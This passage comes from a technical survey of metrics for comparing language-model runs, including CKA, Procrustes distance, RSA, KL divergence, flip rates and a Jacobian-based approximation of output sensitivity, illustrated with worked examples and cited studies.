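CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, so the expected score for unrelated random states is 0.96 with 100 inputs, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.19 with 10,000. Real activations don't spread evenly over all their coordinates, so the relevant number is closer to an effective dimension, the square of the sum of the component variances divided by the sum of their squares. This equals the number of coordinates if all components have equal variance, and 1 if a single component holds all the variance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) confirm in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the chance level of CKA grows with the effective dimension.

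The debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and corrects for the effect of centring. Let K° and L° be the tables with zeros on the diagonal, s and t the totals of their entries, and s(i) and t(i) the totals of row i. The overlap ⟨K, L⟩ becomes

⟨K°, L°⟩ + s t / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) Σ s(i) t(i),

and the same formula, applied to each table with itself, replaces the squared lengths in the denominator. The score now runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero indicates no more agreement than chance would produce, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

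Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices of between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA correctly stayed near zero. They then compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of human brain activity for the same pictures, both with the pictures correctly matched and with the brain data shuffled. For one type of recording, ordinary CKA was the same in both cases, so it gave no evidence of a match. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. For the matched data, it was slightly positive only with the other type of recording.

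The same problem arises with language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a model's states or shuffling which state belonged to which text raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. A prompt that scrambled the model's representations could therefore appear, under ordinary CKA, to have left them largely intact.

In the small example, debiased CKA is 1 for change A and −0.5 for change B. Ordinary CKA is 0.5 for B, which is the lowest score that any assignment of the four changed states to the inputs can produce, so it does not mean that half of the structure has survived. If the states were assigned at random, ordinary CKA would be 1 a third of the time and 0.5 otherwise, averaging 0.67. The debiased scores for the same assignments average exactly zero.

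*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual debiasing correction can err in the opposite direction, making perfectly aligned representations score arbitrarily low if the researcher records only a sample of the neurons. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but a researcher with access to a language model can avoid it by saving every coordinate.

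Published scores are often hard to compare because the name "CKA" covers many formulas. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) uses 12 names to distinguish the versions in five code packages. These versions gave widely different values for the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converts one version's scores into another's.

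### Outliers and moved subsets

A few inputs that move a long way can lower CKA dramatically. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens if part of a set of states moves a distance c in one direction while the rest stays put. Let S be the smaller of the two groups and ρ its share of the inputs. As c grows, CKA between the original and the altered set tends to

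(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (|mean of S|² / mean squared length) × √d,

where d is the effective dimension and all states are centred. If S is a single input of average length among 10,000, and d is 100, the limit is about 10/9,999, or 0.001. The other 9,999 states may be exactly where they were. Once one state is far enough away, nearly all of the variance lies between it and the rest, and the similarity table records little else.

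Davari and colleagues tested this on artificial data by drawing 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moving all the points from one cube together. Every point kept its position relative to the others from its cube, and the cubes remained separate, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. They also took a network's states for 10,000 images, after training it to sort small photographs into ten classes, and moved the states for one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards zero, even though a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered states with more than 90 percent accuracy. Moving the state for a single image had the same effect, but only at distances in the thousands.

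They also retrained the network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while preserving its outputs. Accuracy was 85.9 percent before retraining and stayed at or above 85.4 percent whether they raised or lowered the similarity between all layers. In one retrained network, the states for some inputs from a single class had moved far away from the others, as in the theorem, although the training objective did not require this.

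In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) brought CKA close to zero by moving 2 percent of the points far enough. They did this with both artificial data and 10,000 states from an image model.

This sensitivity can be useful. If a prompt makes a model refuse 2 percent of its inputs and moves the states for those inputs far from the rest, a researcher would want to know. But a prompt that rearranged the states for all inputs, or a single stray activation, could produce the same low score, and CKA alone can't distinguish these cases.

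### Tokens or inputs as rows

The rows of the matrix can be separate inputs or separate tokens. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) takes the state at the last input token of each of 800 problems. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses token positions as rows, and *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) pools the token positions of many texts. CKA measures whether the representations of different problems keep the same relations to one another when the rows are inputs. It measures whether the representations of tokens within a query keep the same relations when the rows are the tokens of that query, and a high score may then only mean that punctuation and nouns still have different representations.

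The choice between using the tokens of one query and using separate inputs also changes the bias. Under the approximation for random states, the chance level in Gemma 2 2B is 0.98 for a 50-token query and 0.74 for 800 separate inputs. If the effective dimension is 50 instead of 2,304, these fall to about 0.50 and 0.06. Ordinary CKA is therefore close to useless on the tokens of a single short query.

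Pooling tokens from many texts gives far more rows, but the rows aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their states tend to resemble each other in any run. Debiasing removes each token's similarity with itself but not its similarity with its neighbours. The number of texts is therefore a safer guide to the amount of evidence than the number of tokens.

Using tokens as rows also brings in the massive activations at the start of a text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) had to exclude the first token because it made the average states of any two words, even random ones, almost identical by cosine. When two runs are compared, the same token can instead make them look very different, because adding a prompt before the text can move that token's row by thousands. For a text of 100 tokens with an effective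 dimension of 25, the CKA limit from Davari and colleagues is about 5/99, or 0.05, even if the other 99 states haven't changed.

### Other ways to compare relations

The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of states to match the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

Procrustes distance = minimum over Q of |XQ − Y|.

Researchers usually centre the states before computing the Procrustes distance, so it ignores a constant shift as well as rotation. It ignores scaling only if they also divide each matrix by its overall size. Unlike the drop in CKA, the distance grows in proportion to small movements, and it gives less weight to the largest components than CKA does. In the BERT experiment, it reached the detection threshold after Ding and colleagues had deleted about 85 percent of the components, when the probe's accuracy was 70 percent. Across their deletion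 tests, its rank correlation with the loss of probe accuracy was 0.86, against 0.75 for CKA. When they varied the layer instead, CKA did slightly better.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, makes a table of the similarities or distances between the states for different inputs in each run, then correlates the tables, leaving out their diagonals. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, point out that the similarity function determines which changes affect the score. Shifts, rotations and overall scaling don't affect it when RSA uses Euclidean distances, but a shift does when RSA uses cosines between uncentred states, because moving all the states relative to the origin changes the angles between them.

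Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both runs. The score stays the same when distances change but the neighbours don't. Soares and colleagues give a case in which a whole cluster of inputs moves far away and the overlap remains 1. The score also depends on k. Shi and colleagues show that with k fixed, adding inputs brings the neighbours closer and makes the score measure finer detail, so scores from input sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

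Soares and colleagues propose a score based only on the order of distances: the share of input triplets for which "A is closer to B than to C" is true in both runs or false in both. Unrelated states score about 0.5 whatever the number of inputs or dimensions, and moving 2 percent of the inputs can't lower a perfect score below about 0.94. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) restricts CKA's similarity table to near neighbours, which makes it much less sensitive to moved clusters, but ordinary CKA with a Gaussian kernel did best on the language part of the paper's benchmark.

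Pointwise similarity gives each input its own score. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, take the cosine between an input's row in K and its row in L. They compared pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA is typically above 0.9 for such pairs, but on average 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often about images with low scores.

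| Measure | Ignores | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | shift, rotation, scaling | 1 | 0.50 |
| Debiased CKA | shift, rotation, scaling | 1 | −0.50 |
| Procrustes distance, centred | shift, rotation | 0 | 2.83 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | shift, rotation, scaling | 1 | −0.50 |
| RSA, uncentred cosines | rotation, length of each state | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Overlap of two nearest neighbours | shift, rotation, scaling, distances within and beyond the neighbour sets | 1 | 0.50 |
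| Pointwise similarity, mean | shift, rotation, scaling | 1 | 0.50 |

The pointwise scores for change B are 0.5 for all four inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 get this score even though they haven't moved, because the score measures relations among inputs and their relations to inputs 3 and 4 have changed. The pointwise score would therefore mislead a researcher who wanted to know which states the prompt had altered, whereas plain displacement identifies those states directly.

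### Two runs of one model share their axes

Kornblith and colleagues had good reason to ignore rotation, because training starts from random weights and nothing determines which neuron will represent what. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the weights that connect to them, produces the same network with different coordinates. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses CKA because separately trained models can carry out the same computation in rotated axes. Kolling and colleagues add that a rotation can make every state perpendicular to its counterpart without losing any information, so directly computing the cosine between two networks' states can be very misleading.

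None of this applies to the same layer in two runs of one model. Both runs apply the same weights to the activations, and those weights don't rotate to match the states. For example, a change C that reverses the sign of every state's second coordinate turns (5, 1) into (5, −1). The log-odds change sign for all four inputs, and a probe that reads the sign of that coordinate now gets every label wrong. But C is a reflection, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar change occurring naturally, in which the factuality direction reversed after some conversations, though only for some topics.

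Scaling raises a similar problem, because CKA ignores scaling around the average state. Most models normalise the length of a state before each step, but this doesn't undo such scaling because it only removes scaling around the origin. For example, doubling each baseline state's distance from the average (4, 0) moves input 1 from (5, 1) to (6, 2). CKA remains 1, while the probability of the first token rises from 73 to 88 percent.

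Klabunde and colleagues make the corresponding point about a network's outputs, where each coordinate has a fixed meaning. A measure that ignored the order of the coordinates would treat two networks as equivalent even if they were certain of different answers. People can rarely name what an intermediate layer's coordinates mean, but the next layer's weights still give each one a fixed role.

CKA's invariances are still useful when a researcher cares only about how inputs differ from one another. If CKA is exactly 1, a linear classifier newly trained on the changed states can do everything that one trained on the baseline states could. CKA is therefore evidence about the information a new classifier could extract from the activations, whereas the model's own later layers are not retrained to fit the changed states. The invariances also help with comparisons within one model that lack shared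 axes. *xKV* (2025), for example, compares the stored attention vectors of different layers and notes that CKA between layers can be high even where the cosines between matching tokens are small.

For two runs at the same layer, a researcher can keep both kinds of information by removing the shift and then the rotation. The total squared displacement is the sum of the part due to the common shift, the part that the best rotation or reflection then removes, and the remaining squared Procrustes distance.

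| Change | Total squared displacement | Common shift | Rotation or reflection | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

CKA is 1 for both A and C, although one is a pure shift and the other a pure reflection. The split distinguishes the two changes and shows that neither is small.

The rotation column is reliable only with many more inputs than effective dimensions. With few inputs, the states in each run are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can map almost any such set onto another whose states have the same lengths. Even unrelated states would then appear to differ mainly by a rotation. The shift is less affected because its estimate is a simple average over inputs.

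## How much the output distribution changes: KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much a prompt or edit changes what the model is about to write. It compares the next-token probabilities in two runs, with and without the change. Displacement, cosine drift and CKA compare activations, so they don't show this change directly. Both runs use the same vocabulary, so there is no layer to choose and no shared component to subtract.

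### Definition and direction

Let p(v) be the probability of token v in the baseline run and q(v) its probability in the changed run. The divergence from baseline to changed run is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Each log ratio counts in proportion to its baseline probability, so KL is the average fall in log-probability for tokens drawn from the baseline run.

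Suppose three tokens have baseline probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prompt changes these to 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.39) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = 0 − 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.15.

The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages over tokens drawn from the changed run. In this example, it is 0.39 ln(0.39/0.3) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.1), or 0.08. The gap between the two divergences widens as the third token becomes less likely in the changed run.

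| Changed probabilities | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.6, 0.3999, 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | infinite | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Each further tenfold fall in the third token's probability adds about 0.23 nats to KL(p‖q), even though the token has hardly any probability left to lose. Tokens that the prompt introduces affect KL(p‖q) much less. If "Sorry" rises from 0.0001 to 0.5 at the expense of a single other token, KL(p‖q) is only 0.69, while KL(q‖p) is 3.9. A researcher who wants to know whether a prompt has introduced refusals should therefore report both directions.

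The difference between the two directions doesn't show which distribution is broader, as *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) points out. If the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the two distributions are equally broad, but KL is 0.57 in one direction and 0.76 in the other.

KL is also hard to interpret when the model is almost certain of its answer. If the baseline run puts nearly all its probability on one token and the changed run puts nearly all on another, KL is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the changed run still gives the first token. That could be 5 nats or 15, although the answer has changed completely in both cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports this kind of instability in a model that had become nearly deterministic after reinforcement learning.

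Softmax never produces an exact zero in theory, but researchers often create zeros by storing only the most likely tokens to save space. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) estimates that, for a million tokens of text, this takes less than half a gigabyte, while storing the full distributions takes roughly 500. If a token is on the baseline's list but missing from the changed run's, KL becomes infinite, so the paper sets a floor on the missing token's log-probability. Another solution is to keep the baseline's top tokens, look up the probabilities of the same tokens in the changed run, and combine all the others into one category. Felicio (2026) did this with 64 tokens in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, and the KL over the full vocabulary was typically 0.3 percent larger.

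The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities altogether. It compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Since m(v) is at least half of p(v) and half of q(v), neither p(v)/m(v) nor q(v)/m(v) exceeds 2, so JS can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Swapping p and q doesn't change it. But JS levels off near the top of its range, so it barely distinguishes a token that has become unlikely from one that has become practically impossible.

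For small changes, KL is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its baseline probability. Halving all the logit changes cuts KL to a quarter, so KL makes small changes look even smaller, as cosine drift does.

Software errors matter most for these small values. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested PyTorch's standard KL function on copies of models with weights rounded to 8 bits. For the two copies closest to the originals, the function understated the mean KL by 19 and 4 percent and returned negative values at 30 and 12 percent of tokens. With the default averaging in 16-bit arithmetic, the result for one 8-bit copy ranged from 0 to 58 percent of the true value, depending on the batch size. When the calculation started from the logits instead, the result varied by less than 0.5 percent.

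### One token, a fixed text or whole answers

The simplest protocol compares the two runs at a single position, usually where the answer begins. *MechRL* (2026) does this to test whether a small set of connections in GPT-2 is enough to perform a task. It divides the KL by the KL with every connection cut and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1 and an empty set scores 0. Comparing a single position suits one-token answers, but with longer answers the KL may reflect only a different opening word or miss a difference that appears ten words later.

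A fixed-text comparison feeds the same words through both runs and averages the KL over all positions. This covers more of the answer, but the average doesn't show how the divergence is distributed. Over 100 tokens, a mean of 0.01 nats could come from 0.01 nats at every token or from 1 nat at one token and nothing elsewhere. Felicio found that the divergence was much less evenly spread across tokens in school maths problems, where most tokens were nearly certain, than in ordinary prose. A researcher should look at the individual positions as well as the mean.

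Neither protocol lets the model follow its own changed choices. For that, the researcher needs the divergence between distributions over whole answers, P and Q. The formula is the same with answers in place of tokens, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that the sum then covers infinitely many possible texts, so exact calculation is out of reach for a neural language model. The chain rule connects the whole-answer divergence to the next-token values:

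KL(P‖Q) = average, over answers y drawn from the baseline, of Σ KL(pₙ‖qₙ),

where pₙ and qₙ are the two runs' distributions for the nth token after the same first n − 1 tokens of y, and the end of the answer counts as a token.

Suppose the baseline begins a two-token answer with "Yes" 90 percent of the time and "No" 10 percent of the time. The KL is 0.05 at the first token, 0.02 at the second token after "Yes", and 1 after "No". The whole-answer KL is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.17. A fixed text that begins with "Yes" gives a total of 0.07, because it leaves out the second token after "No", where the runs differ most.

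In practice, researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers from the baseline and averaging ln(P(y)/Q(y)). The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative because the changed run may give some of the sampled answers a higher probability than the baseline does. Amini and colleagues replace the sampled token's log ratio at each step with the exact KL over the whole vocabulary, which needs no further runs of the model. Their estimate can't be negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the standard estimate. When they compared GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews, their method gave the most stable estimates of the methods tested.

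Whole-answer KL grows with answer length, so 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. It also counts two wordings of the same answer as different outcomes, so a change of style can raise it more than a change of fact. The samples come from the baseline, so they almost never include answers that only the changed run would give. Sampling from the changed run and calculating the reverse divergence covers those answers.

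### The logit difference between two answers

KL responds to any change in the distribution, including changes unrelated to the question under study. The logit difference is more specific: in the patching example with the Louvre and the Colosseum, it is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A patch that raises the logits of all city names by the same amount increases KL but doesn't change the logit difference.

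Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference when metrics disagree, largely because a transformer builds its logits by addition. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference does so whatever the starting point, apart from the effect of normalisation. The same addition raises a probability from 27 to 73 percent if the log-odds start at −1, but only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent if they start at 4. However, a patch that only damages the model can also raise the logit difference, because pushing the output towards uniform probabilities lowers the logit of a confident wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

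KL divergence is useful when some components work against others. A researcher who finds half of the components that help with a task and none of those that hinder it may seem to have recovered the model's full performance. KL would show that the components don't reproduce the model's behavior if the rest of the output distribution differed from the full model's, but it would also include variation unrelated to the task.

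Zhang and Nanda compared the metrics on GPT-2 small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. They ran the model on an altered sentence, restored one attention head at a time from the original run, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. For KL, a head's effect was how much restoring it reduced the divergence from the original output.

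Earlier work had identified two heads that strongly lower the correct name's score. When Zhang and Nanda altered the sentence by swapping one name for the other, the logit difference and KL detected both heads, while the probability of the correct name detected only one. When they instead added random noise to the name's embedding, the logit difference detected three of the four heads in another group, and KL detected only two. Every metric missed some heads that the earlier work had found, so failure to detect a head was weak evidence that it didn't matter.

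A directional version of KL divergence shows which of the two original outputs the patched output is closer to, across the whole vocabulary. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) calculates it by taking the patched output's divergence from each original and subtracting one from the other. The paper used it to check results based on the logit difference, and the two metrics performed similarly.

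### How many top tokens change

The flip rate is the share of positions where the model's most likely token changes. This may be all that matters to a user who always takes that token. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses "flips" slightly differently, for the share of test answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate is easy to interpret but depends on a threshold, so a fall in the top token's probability from 51 to 49 percent can count as a flip, while a fall from 99 to 51 percent does not.

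Felicio measured how flips relate to KL by compressing or otherwise perturbing 19 language models in 802 ways and comparing each copy with its original on fixed texts. For a given model and text, the flip rate rose roughly with the square root of KL. When a perturbation is small, the gap between the two leading logits changes in proportion to the perturbation's size, while KL grows with the square of that size, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves the number of flips.

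This relation doesn't carry over from one text to another, because researchers average KL over tokens before taking the square root. If 100 tokens have a mean KL of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1 when the divergence is spread evenly and 0.01 when a single token has all of it. The number of flips can therefore differ greatly at the same mean KL. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent. The copy with more flips had the lower KL in 0.2 percent of pairs that shared a model and text, but in 10.8 percent of pairs across different models and texts.

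Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, did much better, misordering only 1.3 percent of the pairs across models and texts. The flip rate was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. Felicio explains this ratio by showing that compression disturbs the logits much as random noise does. Prompts and steering vectors are designed to push the logits in a particular direction, so the ratio may not hold for them.

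Rounding can also distort flip counts. Many models store logits at such low precision that the top two are exactly equal at some positions, typically about 1 percent of them in Felicio's data. When the perturbation is tiny, these ties account for most of the flips, so the final logits need higher precision.

A given KL does not correspond to a fixed loss of ability. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added noise to six models, and all of them kept their original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01. At higher values, the effect on accuracy depends on the type of change. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B. Both produced a KL of 0.10 nats on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points and the other raised it by 5.

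### The small example

In the small example, change A raises the log-odds of the first output token by 3 for every input. For inputs 1 and 3, the probability of that token goes from 73 to 98 percent, and the KL is 0.51 nats. For inputs 2 and 4, it goes from 27 to 88 percent, and the KL is 1.01 nats. The mean over the four inputs is 0.76 nats. Under change B, the probability goes from 73 to 27 percent for input 3 and from 27 to 73 percent for input 4, which gives a KL of 0.46 nats for each. The probabilities for inputs 1 and 2 don't change, so the mean is 0.23 nats.

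| Measure | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL, baseline to changed | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Mean KL, changed to baseline | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Mean total variation | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mean change in logit difference | +3 | 0 |
| Mean size of that change | 3 | 1 |
| Flip rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Change A is larger by every measure here except the flip rate, which is the same for both changes. Relative displacement gives the same ranking, and CKA gives the opposite one. The two logit-difference rows match the movement along the direction (0, 1).

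### Choosing layers by KL or by cosine

A measure of change can also guide decisions about which parts of a model to alter. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) compares KL with cosine for this purpose. Layer patching, which is different from activation patching, starts with a small student model trained to imitate a larger teacher and replaces the student's layers with the corresponding blocks of teacher layers. Each replacement produces a model of intermediate size, and the order of replacement strongly affects how good those models are.

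KLPatch, a method from Kangaslahti and colleagues, chooses the order in which to replace layers. At each step, it tries replacing each remaining layer, measures the KL from the teacher's output to the patched model's on 64 text samples, and keeps the replacement with the lowest value. On classification tasks, the resulting order beat all 200 random orders for Qwen3-4B and Pythia-6.9B, and all but one for Qwen3-8B. Choosing layers by the cosine between the student's and teacher's last-layer activations instead of KL produced clearly worse models. Choosing them by how well the patched model predicted real text worked nearly as well as KL.

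This is good evidence that KL is the better guide when the aim is to preserve a model's output. The test measured how well the finished models performed, so it doesn't show whether KL is the better measure of internal change. On Llama-3.2-3B, ordering the replacements by KL worked far worse than replacing layers from first to last. Requiring the first layer to be replaced first fixed the problem. KLPatch makes the best single replacement at each step, so it can miss a layer whose replacement helps only in combination with later ones.

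For other questions, distance between activations can be more informative than KL. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved an early activation in small steps and recorded both the KL and the distance between last-layer activations. They preferred distance because the KL plots tended to obscure the initial steps, where the model barely responded. KL starts out almost flat even if the logits move steadily, because it grows with the square of a small change in the logits.

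### Changes that don't affect the next token

If the output in the small example depended only on the first coordinate, KL would be zero under both changes, because neither alters that coordinate. In a real model, a change like this at a middle layer could still affect later tokens through attention, even if it doesn't affect the current one. For instance, an instruction to end an answer in French might barely affect the first word but determine the language of the last sentence. Single-position KL at the first word would miss this later effect, while fixed-text or whole-answer KL could detect it if the text reached the last sentence.

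*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found internal differences that its output measures barely detected. The researchers ran nine models with and without a passage in the context, then used the change to classify the passage as from before or after a certain date, a proxy for whether it was in the training data. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random passage from one period above a random passage from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers using mainly the displacement of activations scored 0.84 on average, while those using KL and a measure of how much the generated text changed scored 0.58.

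The comparison favours the activations, however, because Yu and colleagues used 10 to 23 numbers per passage for the displacement, one for each selected layer, but reduced the KL over the whole generated text to a single number. The full output distributions may contain information that this number leaves out. The result shows that a KL summary can miss an internal difference, but it doesn't show that the difference had no effect on the output.

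### Intended and unintended divergence

A prompt meant to change the answer should produce a large KL on the question it concerns. If a researcher adds "Answer in French", most of the divergence is the intended effect, and KL on the same question can't distinguish that effect from damage to the model's knowledge. To measure unintended changes, the researcher has to apply the same prompt or edit to unrelated questions, where the output ought to stay the same. A language instruction changes the wording of every answer, so a better test in that case is the logit difference between right and wrong options labelled A and B.

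*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering towards one behaviour changes others, and points out that unrelated questions reveal a side effect only if they give the affected behaviour a chance to occur. Arithmetic questions, for example, would seldom reveal that a model now refuses too often, so the study includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Stronger steering disturbs the output more, so *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) divides the mean KL by the size of the steering effect. This ratio still depends on steering strength, because KL grows with the square of a small change in the logits. If doubling the strength doubles the effect, it roughly quadruples the KL, so the ratio doubles for the same steering direction. It is fairer to adjust each intervention until all of them have the same intended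 effect, then measure KL on the unrelated questions.

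## Why internal shifts of equal size have unequal effects on the output

In the small example, moving input 1 a distance of 3 from (5, 1) to (8, 1) leaves the output probabilities unchanged, while moving it the same distance to (5, 4) produces a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. In real models too, the effect of a displacement depends on its direction, starting point and length. For small displacements, a simple formula predicts the effect.

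### The local approximation

Because KL is about half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes when these are small, a researcher who wants to predict it from a displacement δ at a middle layer needs to know how δ changes the logits. If δ is small, the rest of the network responds almost linearly, and the final state (after the last normalisation) changes by Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each coordinate of the final state changes with each coordinate of the chosen activation. The logit of token v then changes by w(v) · Jδ, where w(v) is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Taking the variance over tokens gives

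KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ,

where H is the covariance of the rows w(v) under the baseline probabilities. An expression of the form δᵀGδ is called a quadratic form.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive this formula and show that its error shrinks with the cube of the displacement's length. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains why treating the network as linear gives the right second-order answer. The network's curvature enters the second derivative of KL only through a term that has the first derivative as a factor. KL is at its minimum at the baseline state, so the first derivative is zero and the term vanishes.

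In the small example, J is the identity matrix and the only nonzero entry of G is p(1 − p), for the second coordinate, where p is the probability of the first token. That entry is 0.197 for all four inputs. For a shift of 0.3 along the second coordinate, the formula predicts a KL of 0.0088 nats, close to the true values of 0.0084 for inputs 1 and 3 and 0.0092 for inputs 2 and 4. For change A, a shift of 3, it predicts 0.88 nats for every input, but the true values are 0.51 and 1.01.

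*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the formula on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 cases with small displacements at three depths, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula is therefore accurate when the displacement is small enough.

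### Amplified and ignored directions

A displacement can have little effect on the output because later layers shrink it, which J describes, or because the change that reaches the final state hardly alters the probabilities, which H describes. The probabilities barely change if the logits of all the plausible tokens rise equally, or if only very unlikely tokens are affected. H also depends on how confident the model is. At log-odds of 4, p(1 − p) is 0.018, so a small displacement has about an eleventh of the effect it would have at log-odds of 1. Moving the log-odds from 6 to 9 produces a KL of 0.005 nats, about a hundredth of the KL produced by moving them from 1 to 4.

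The eigenvalues of G give the model's sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates, Wang and colleagues found that they fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, was between 2 and 17 percent of the coordinates, depending on the layer. At the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was below 0.2 percent, or about eight directions out of 4,096. (The method used for these larger models kept only 50 directions, so it could not have given more than 1.2 percent.)

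If the output were equally sensitive to eight of 4,096 directions and unaffected by the rest, a shift in a random direction would produce, on average, 1/512 of the KL divergence produced by a shift of the same size along one of those eight. This is because most of the random shift would be in directions that don't affect the output.

This unevenness matters for steering. Wang and colleagues used G to find the displacement that changes a verb's form, such as "run" to "runs", with the least predicted KL, and compared it with following the gradient of the verb-form score. For the same change in verb form, following the gradient disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens more, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small and, in early and middle layers, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. About three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, where the sensitivities are more even,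 the difference was no longer significant.

A displacement's length also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose an engineer multiplied one coordinate of an activation by ten and adjusted the later computation to compensate. The model's outputs would be identical, but any displacement along that coordinate would be ten times longer. G would change to match, so the predicted KL would stay the same. Picozzi argues on these grounds that the output determines a natural measure of distance between activations, which differs from ordinary length.

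The ordinary size of a shift can still be a fair guide to its effect on the output. Picozzi removed individual features from activations in Pythia-410M, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Over 303 removals, the measured KL had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the predicted KL and 0.896 with how strongly the feature was active.

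Changing an activation's length usually affects the output less than changing its direction. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared displacements of equal size in Pythia-410M on 281 sentences, and found that changes of direction raised the model's prediction loss far more than changes of length. Normalisation helps explain this, because it discards the length of the final state. Just before the last normalisation, G therefore gives no weight to a small displacement that changes only the state's length.

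### Plateaus

The formula uses the values of J and H at the baseline state, but both change as the activation moves. Picozzi measured how this affects a related prediction, the ratio of the KL from ordinary steering to the KL from steering adjusted with G. As the step size increased, the measured ratio fell from 92 to 86 to 76 percent of the predicted ratio.

The formula can fail much more abruptly, because a model may barely respond to a displacement until the displacement reaches a certain size. Researchers call this region of weak response an activation plateau. KL starts out almost flat even without a plateau, so the distance between last-layer activations is a better test for one. In a linear network, that distance would grow in proportion to the displacement.

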